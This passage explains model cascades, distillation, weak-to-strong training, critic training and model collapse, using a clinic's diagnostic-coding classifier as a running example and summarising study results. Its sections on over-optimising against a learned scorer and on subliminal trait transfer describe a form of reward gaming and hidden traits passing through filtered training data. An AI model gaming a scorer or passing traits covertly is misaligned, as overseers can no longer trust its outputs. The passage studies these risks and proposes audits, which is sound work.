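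The teacher can pass on its chosen answer, known as a hard label, or its probabilities for all the possible answers, known as soft labels. Suppose that the large model gives asthma 60 per cent and bronchitis 40 for a certain note, while the classifier gives them 90 and 10. With the hard label "asthma", training pushes the classifier's 90 per cent even higher. With soft labels, training shrinks the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which builders often measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

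sum over answers of p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

If the large model gives two labels probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the classifier gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It reaches zero only when the classifier also gives 60% and 40%, so training on these probabilities, called soft labels, preserves the large model's uncertainty. Soft labels are available only if the large model's interface provides its probabilities.

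A small model can also learn from the large one without any change to its weights. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Inter-Cascade. When the small model escalates a question, the large model answers it and writes a general strategy for solving similar problems. A program stores the question, the strategy and the answer. For each new question, it finds the two most similar stored questions and adds their strategies and answers to the small model's prompt. The small model then answers, and the system escalates the question as usual if the model's confidence is below a threshold.

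The main tests paired GPT-3.5-turbo with the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared Inter-Cascade with an ordinary cascade. Figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary cascade | Accuracy, Inter-Cascade | Escalated, ordinary cascade | Escalated, Inter-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (maths from templates) | 66.0 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 30.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 59.0 | 60.6 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
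| BarExamQA (law) | 57.4 | 58.7 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 71.7 | 75.7 | 18.7 | 2.6 |

On the two maths benchmarks, accuracy excludes questions that neither model was confident enough to answer. GSM-Symbolic repeats the same stories with different numbers, so a stored strategy often fits the next question almost exactly. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, which doesn't repeat questions this way. Longer prompts made the small model process 148 per cent more tokens on GSM-Symbolic, but the total cost still fell by half.

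The strategies themselves reduced escalation. When the program added similar questions and answers without strategies, escalation on GSM-Symbolic rose to 65.2 per cent. With randomly chosen strategies, it was 54.2 per cent.

GPT-3.5-turbo alone solved only 13 per cent of a sample of GSM-Symbolic problems, which is surprisingly low for school maths. Part of the gain may therefore come from examples that showed it how to lay out a solution. But a newer pair, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the small model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the large one, also improved. Its accuracy rose from 79.1 to 85.5 per cent, and escalation fell from 19.1 to 9.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 89.3 per cent, so it is still the better choice when accuracy matters more than savings.

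Nobody checks the strategies, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. Accuracy still rose, but a wrong strategy can reappear in the prompt for every similar question.

### Confident errors that never reach the teacher

Both methods collect lessons only from escalated cases. If the small model is confident but wrong, the cascade keeps its answer without correction.

Suppose the clinic's classifier codes 1,000 notes, keeps 600 and escalates 400 to the large model. It is wrong on 60 of the kept notes and 180 of the escalated ones. The clinic retrains it on the large model's codes for the 400, which halves its errors on notes like those but leaves its errors on the others unchanged. Total errors fall from 240 to 150, but the share made with high confidence rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The retrained classifier also escalates fewer notes the next month, so the clinic collects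 fewer corrections. In practice, retraining would probably also fix some errors on the kept notes, so the high-confidence share would rise less.

The problem gets worse if the clinic also trains on the classifier's answers to notes it didn't escalate. Suppose a new heart specialist writes "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, while the clinic's other doctors use it for multiple sclerosis. Out of 100 such notes, the classifier confidently chooses multiple sclerosis on 90 and escalates 10. Even if the large model corrects all 10, the training data for these notes contains 90 wrong codes and 10 right ones.

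On MedMCQA, Inter-Cascade sent only 2.6 per cent of questions to the large model, which left little chance for correction. The small model answered the rest, and about 24 per cent of those answers were wrong. None of these errors could lead to a new strategy. The large model alone scored 83 per cent on a separate sample, so it could probably have corrected some of them.

### From the small model to the large one

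A small model can also label training data for a large one. For a clinic that wants to fine-tune a large open model, its own classifier may be the cheapest source of labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller ones that they had fine-tuned for the task, and found that the large models could outperform the smaller ones, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. Their explanation was that the large model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and that even imperfect labels teach it to apply that knowledge.

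In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. On average, the students scored 75.1 per cent before training and the fine-tuned teachers 79.2, so the teachers were smaller but started out better at the task, as the clinic's classifier might be. After training on the teachers' labels, the students averaged 82.5 per cent, compared with 86.3 for students trained on true labels.

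Students gained less when their mistakes already resembled the teacher's. The similarity between the two models, adjusted for the agreement expected from their accuracies, had a correlation of −0.85 with the gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student reduced the correlation to −0.35. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't prove that making two models less alike would increase the gain.

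Goel and colleagues also looked at where the students' right answers came from. When the teacher was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it must have relied on its own knowledge. When the teacher was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned something the large model lacked. Some of those successes may be luck, since two training runs of the same model can differ on hard questions.

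The most accurate teacher doesn't always produce the best student. In a theoretical analysis, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a teacher's squared error into a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it can't. In the simplest case, the student's error is

its error when trained on perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that it can reproduce

A less accurate teacher can be the better choice if the student can't reproduce most of its errors. For example, a student might have an error of 1 when trained on perfect labels. If teacher X has an error of 5 but the student can reproduce only 1 of it, the student ends with an error of 2. If teacher Y has an error of 3 and the student can reproduce all of it, the student ends with an error of 4.

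The proof covers a restricted class of students, such as a linear model on top of fixed features, and not full fine-tuning of a language model. By analogy, though, scattered errors in the classifier's codes may average out, while a consistent mistake about "MS" is a simple rule that a large model can learn. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which teacher to use, because two situations can look identical without labels but require opposite choices.

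A builder can try to remove the teacher's wrong labels before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is right. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on a different set of questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

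In one test, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 teacher scored 43.1 per cent. Its 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8 per cent before training, 74.7 after training on the teacher's unfiltered labels, 80.9 with filtered labels and 81.2 with true labels. Filtering by the teacher's confidence gave only 75.1, since a confident model can still be wrong.

Filtering the labels helped less when the teacher model was better. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 86.0 per cent with unfiltered labels from a smaller Qwen3 model, 87.1 with filtered labels and 87.0 with true labels. The filter also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it tends to keep easier examples, so a clinic should check how many rare diagnoses remain after filtering.

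### Critics that go out of date

A critic can become less useful as its executor learns. Early in training, the critic may need to point out that the executor has misunderstood the task. Later, the same advice is redundant, and the critic has to find subtler faults. For example, Polezhaev and colleagues' adviser hardly helped once its executor had improved.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the two models together with a method named ECHO. The executor attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score, then writes eight critiques. The executor tries again with each critique, and the new scores determine how both models change. If the score before a critique is s₀ and the score after it is s₁, the critic earns

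ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15, but 0.29 for raising it from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula therefore encourages the critic to look for the remaining faults in work that is nearly right.

The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 executor with a critic of the same size.

| Training method | WebShop (online shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (experiments) | DeepSearch (research questions) |
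|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic and executor trained together | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

Joint training gave the highest score in all four environments, and the frozen critic did worse than no critic in two of them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the critic going out of date, and they found that the main causes of failure did change as the executor learned. But they appear to have frozen the critic from the start, so it was also never trained. Testing a critic that was trained with an early executor and then frozen would separate the effect of going out of date from the effect of lacking training.

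Joint training also needs access to both models' weights. A developer who rents access to the large model can't train the two models jointly, but can retrain a small critic whenever the provider changes the large model.

### Optimising too hard against a learned scorer

Joint training relies on one scorer for both models. If that scorer is a trained model, the critic can learn to recommend whatever the scorer overrates, and the executor can learn to comply. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't measure it. Their environments mostly score the agent by fixed rules, such as checking whether it completed the household task.

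A simple model shows why a learned scorer becomes less helpful as the executor improves. Let each score be the output's true quality plus an independent error, both following normal distributions, with variances Q and E across the executor's outputs. If an output scores s points above average, its expected quality is above average by

s × Q / (Q + E)

When Q and E are equal, half of an apparent gain is real. As the executor improves, its outputs may become more alike in quality, which lowers Q. If Q falls to a quarter of E, only a fifth of an apparent gain is real.

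In that model, choosing outputs with higher scores still improves quality a little. Quality can stall or fall when training leads to a kind of output that the scorer consistently overrates. This happened in Zhou's experiment with a model trained on its own judgements. The penalty for moving far from the starting model slows this process but can't correct the scorer. The builder needs results from outside the loop to decide when to stop training.

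### Losing rare cases

Repeated training on model outputs can also erase rare cases. If a diagnosis appears in 1 of 1,000 notes and a model trained on those notes reproduces their frequencies exactly, the chance that a new set of 1,000 generated notes leaves out the diagnosis is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model trained only on that set can't recover it. If every generation trains only on notes from the one before, the chance that the diagnosis has disappeared is about 53 per cent after two generations and 73 per cent after five.

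Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and quality model collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) summarises the work on it and the main response, which is to keep the real data and add generated data to it. In the example, this keeps the one real note with the rare diagnosis in every training set. In simple regression models, replacing the data each time makes the error grow steadily with the number of generations, while adding to it keeps the error below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original size.

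That reply may not cover every case. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which even a very small share of generated data can cause collapse. The results depend on how the researchers model the data and define collapse.

The clinic is at less risk than these experiments suggest, because its notes come from real patients and only the codes come from models. Rare illnesses keep appearing in the notes, but their codes can still disappear if the large model repeatedly assigns a more common diagnosis and the classifier learns to do the same.

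### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the content of training examples may not reveal everything a student model learns from them. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, and filter out any response that contains anything other than numbers. After fine-tuning on the remaining responses, a student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

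Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Too few or too many additional weights weakened the effect, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 19.9 per cent when given different ones.

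Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that they must, because the student has to link the same patterns in the numbers to the same trait. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that number sequences could pass traits between models that differed in starting weights, size or architecture. The effect also survived full fine-tuning in their small models.

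The transfer of preferences from teacher to student was usually much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student showed a stronger preference than any comparison student in 97 per cent of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increase in that group was 61.1 points, however, so the effect can be strong in a particular pair.

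Traits passed more consistently through soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student wrote ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities for it. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Removing animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the effect, so those names carried much of the preference even though the text never mentioned bears.

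Most of the detailed tests by Tang and colleagues used models with only 160 million parameters, and the traits were harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. They don't show that a large model would pass on its errors in medical coding this way. But they are a reason for builders to test the student's behaviour as well as filter its data, especially when the student shares a base model with the teacher or trains on soft labels.

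### Whether the models' errors become more alike

Distillation trains a student model to give the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, so it should make the two models' errors more alike. None of the studies here tests this directly. When Goel and colleagues compared similarity across many models, they left out pairs from the same developer, partly because distillation could have distorted the result.

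In the closest experiment on training, Vu and colleagues gave three copies of a small model different specialities, two in science and one in maths, then trained them for 15 generations. When half the training data came from the three models' shared outputs, each model improved on subjects it had not specialised in, and their performance on each task became nearly the same. But the researchers measured average loss on each task, and models with the same average loss can still fail on different questions.

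Wang and colleagues found that models' answers converged without any training. In each round, three models from different companies read posts from a shared store, wrote a sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and added it to the store. The store began with 20 human posts and held 180 generated ones after 60 rounds. A measure of the distance between the models' answers fell from about 20 to 5. A shared store of strategies might have a similar effect, but the Bitcoin question had no right answer, and the test had no comparison group of models that couldn't read one another's posts.

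The earlier table of 100 questions shows what a direct test should look for. Suppose that after distillation the small model gets right 12 of the 21 questions that only the large model had got right, but gets wrong 2 of the 6 that only the small model had got right.

| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 70 | 80 |
| Large model right | 85 | 85 |
| Only the small model right | 6 | 4 |
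| Both wrong | 9 | 11 |
| Oracle ceiling | 91 | 89 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The small model is 10 points more accurate on its own, but it can now correct fewer of the large model's errors. A real test would also need a second small model, trained on the same number of labels from people. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether the errors had become more alike because the small model learned from the large one or because it had become more accurate.

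### Safeguards

Staff can audit a random sample of the notes that the classifier kept, both to monitor the cascade and to collect training data. If the classifier was confidently wrong on 60 of the 600 notes it kept, an audit of 60 notes should find about 6 of those errors. Each audited note represents ten kept notes, so the clinic can give it a weight of 10 in training and each escalated note a weight of 1. The weighted data then matches the real workload of 600 kept notes and 400 escalated ones. Six errors are few to learn from, so the clinic may want to sample more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as among notes from new doctors, but it then has to lower the weights of those notes to match.

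Staff should also check some of the escalated notes, because otherwise the large model's mistakes become the classifier's training data. They should choose each code before seeing either model's answer. The clinic needs to reserve some of these staff labels for testing and include others in every round of training, with plenty of rare diagnoses among them. If it also records which model and version produced every other label or strategy, it can remove the affected ones when an audit finds a fault.

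As with any upgrade, the clinic should measure shared errors again and reset the escalation threshold after each round of training. A more accurate classifier doesn't always work better with the large model. If the classifier handles most notes alone, the clinic may accept a lower oracle ceiling in return for the higher accuracy. If its main job is to catch the large model's mistakes, the older version may be better.
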